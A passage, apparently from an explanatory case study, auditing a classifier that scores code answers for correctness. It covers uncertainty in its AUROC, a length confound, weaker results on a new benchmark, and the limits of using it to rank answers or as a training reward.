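The 0.55 is also uncertain. If the scores within each problem are independent, its standard error is about 0.024, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.60. If the true value is 0.55 and the scores are normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers would raise the success rate on the hard problems from 20% to about 25%.

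The developer finds that length alone has an AUROC of 0.54 on the same-prompt pairs. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the classifier's AUROC drops to 0.51. Its small advantage over chance may therefore come from length, although the 0.51 is less certain because it comes from fewer pairs. On a new benchmark, the classifier scores 0.68 overall and 0.50 on same-prompt pairs.

The audit suggests that the classifier helps identify problems where answers are likely to fail, and so where tests or human review are most needed, though it does this less well on the new benchmark. Whether to send those problems to a stronger model depends on how well that model handles them. Users should not rely on the classifier to choose between answers to the same prompt, or use it as a reward for training. The embeddings may still contain information about correctness, which a classifier trained on pairs of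 answers to the same prompt might find.
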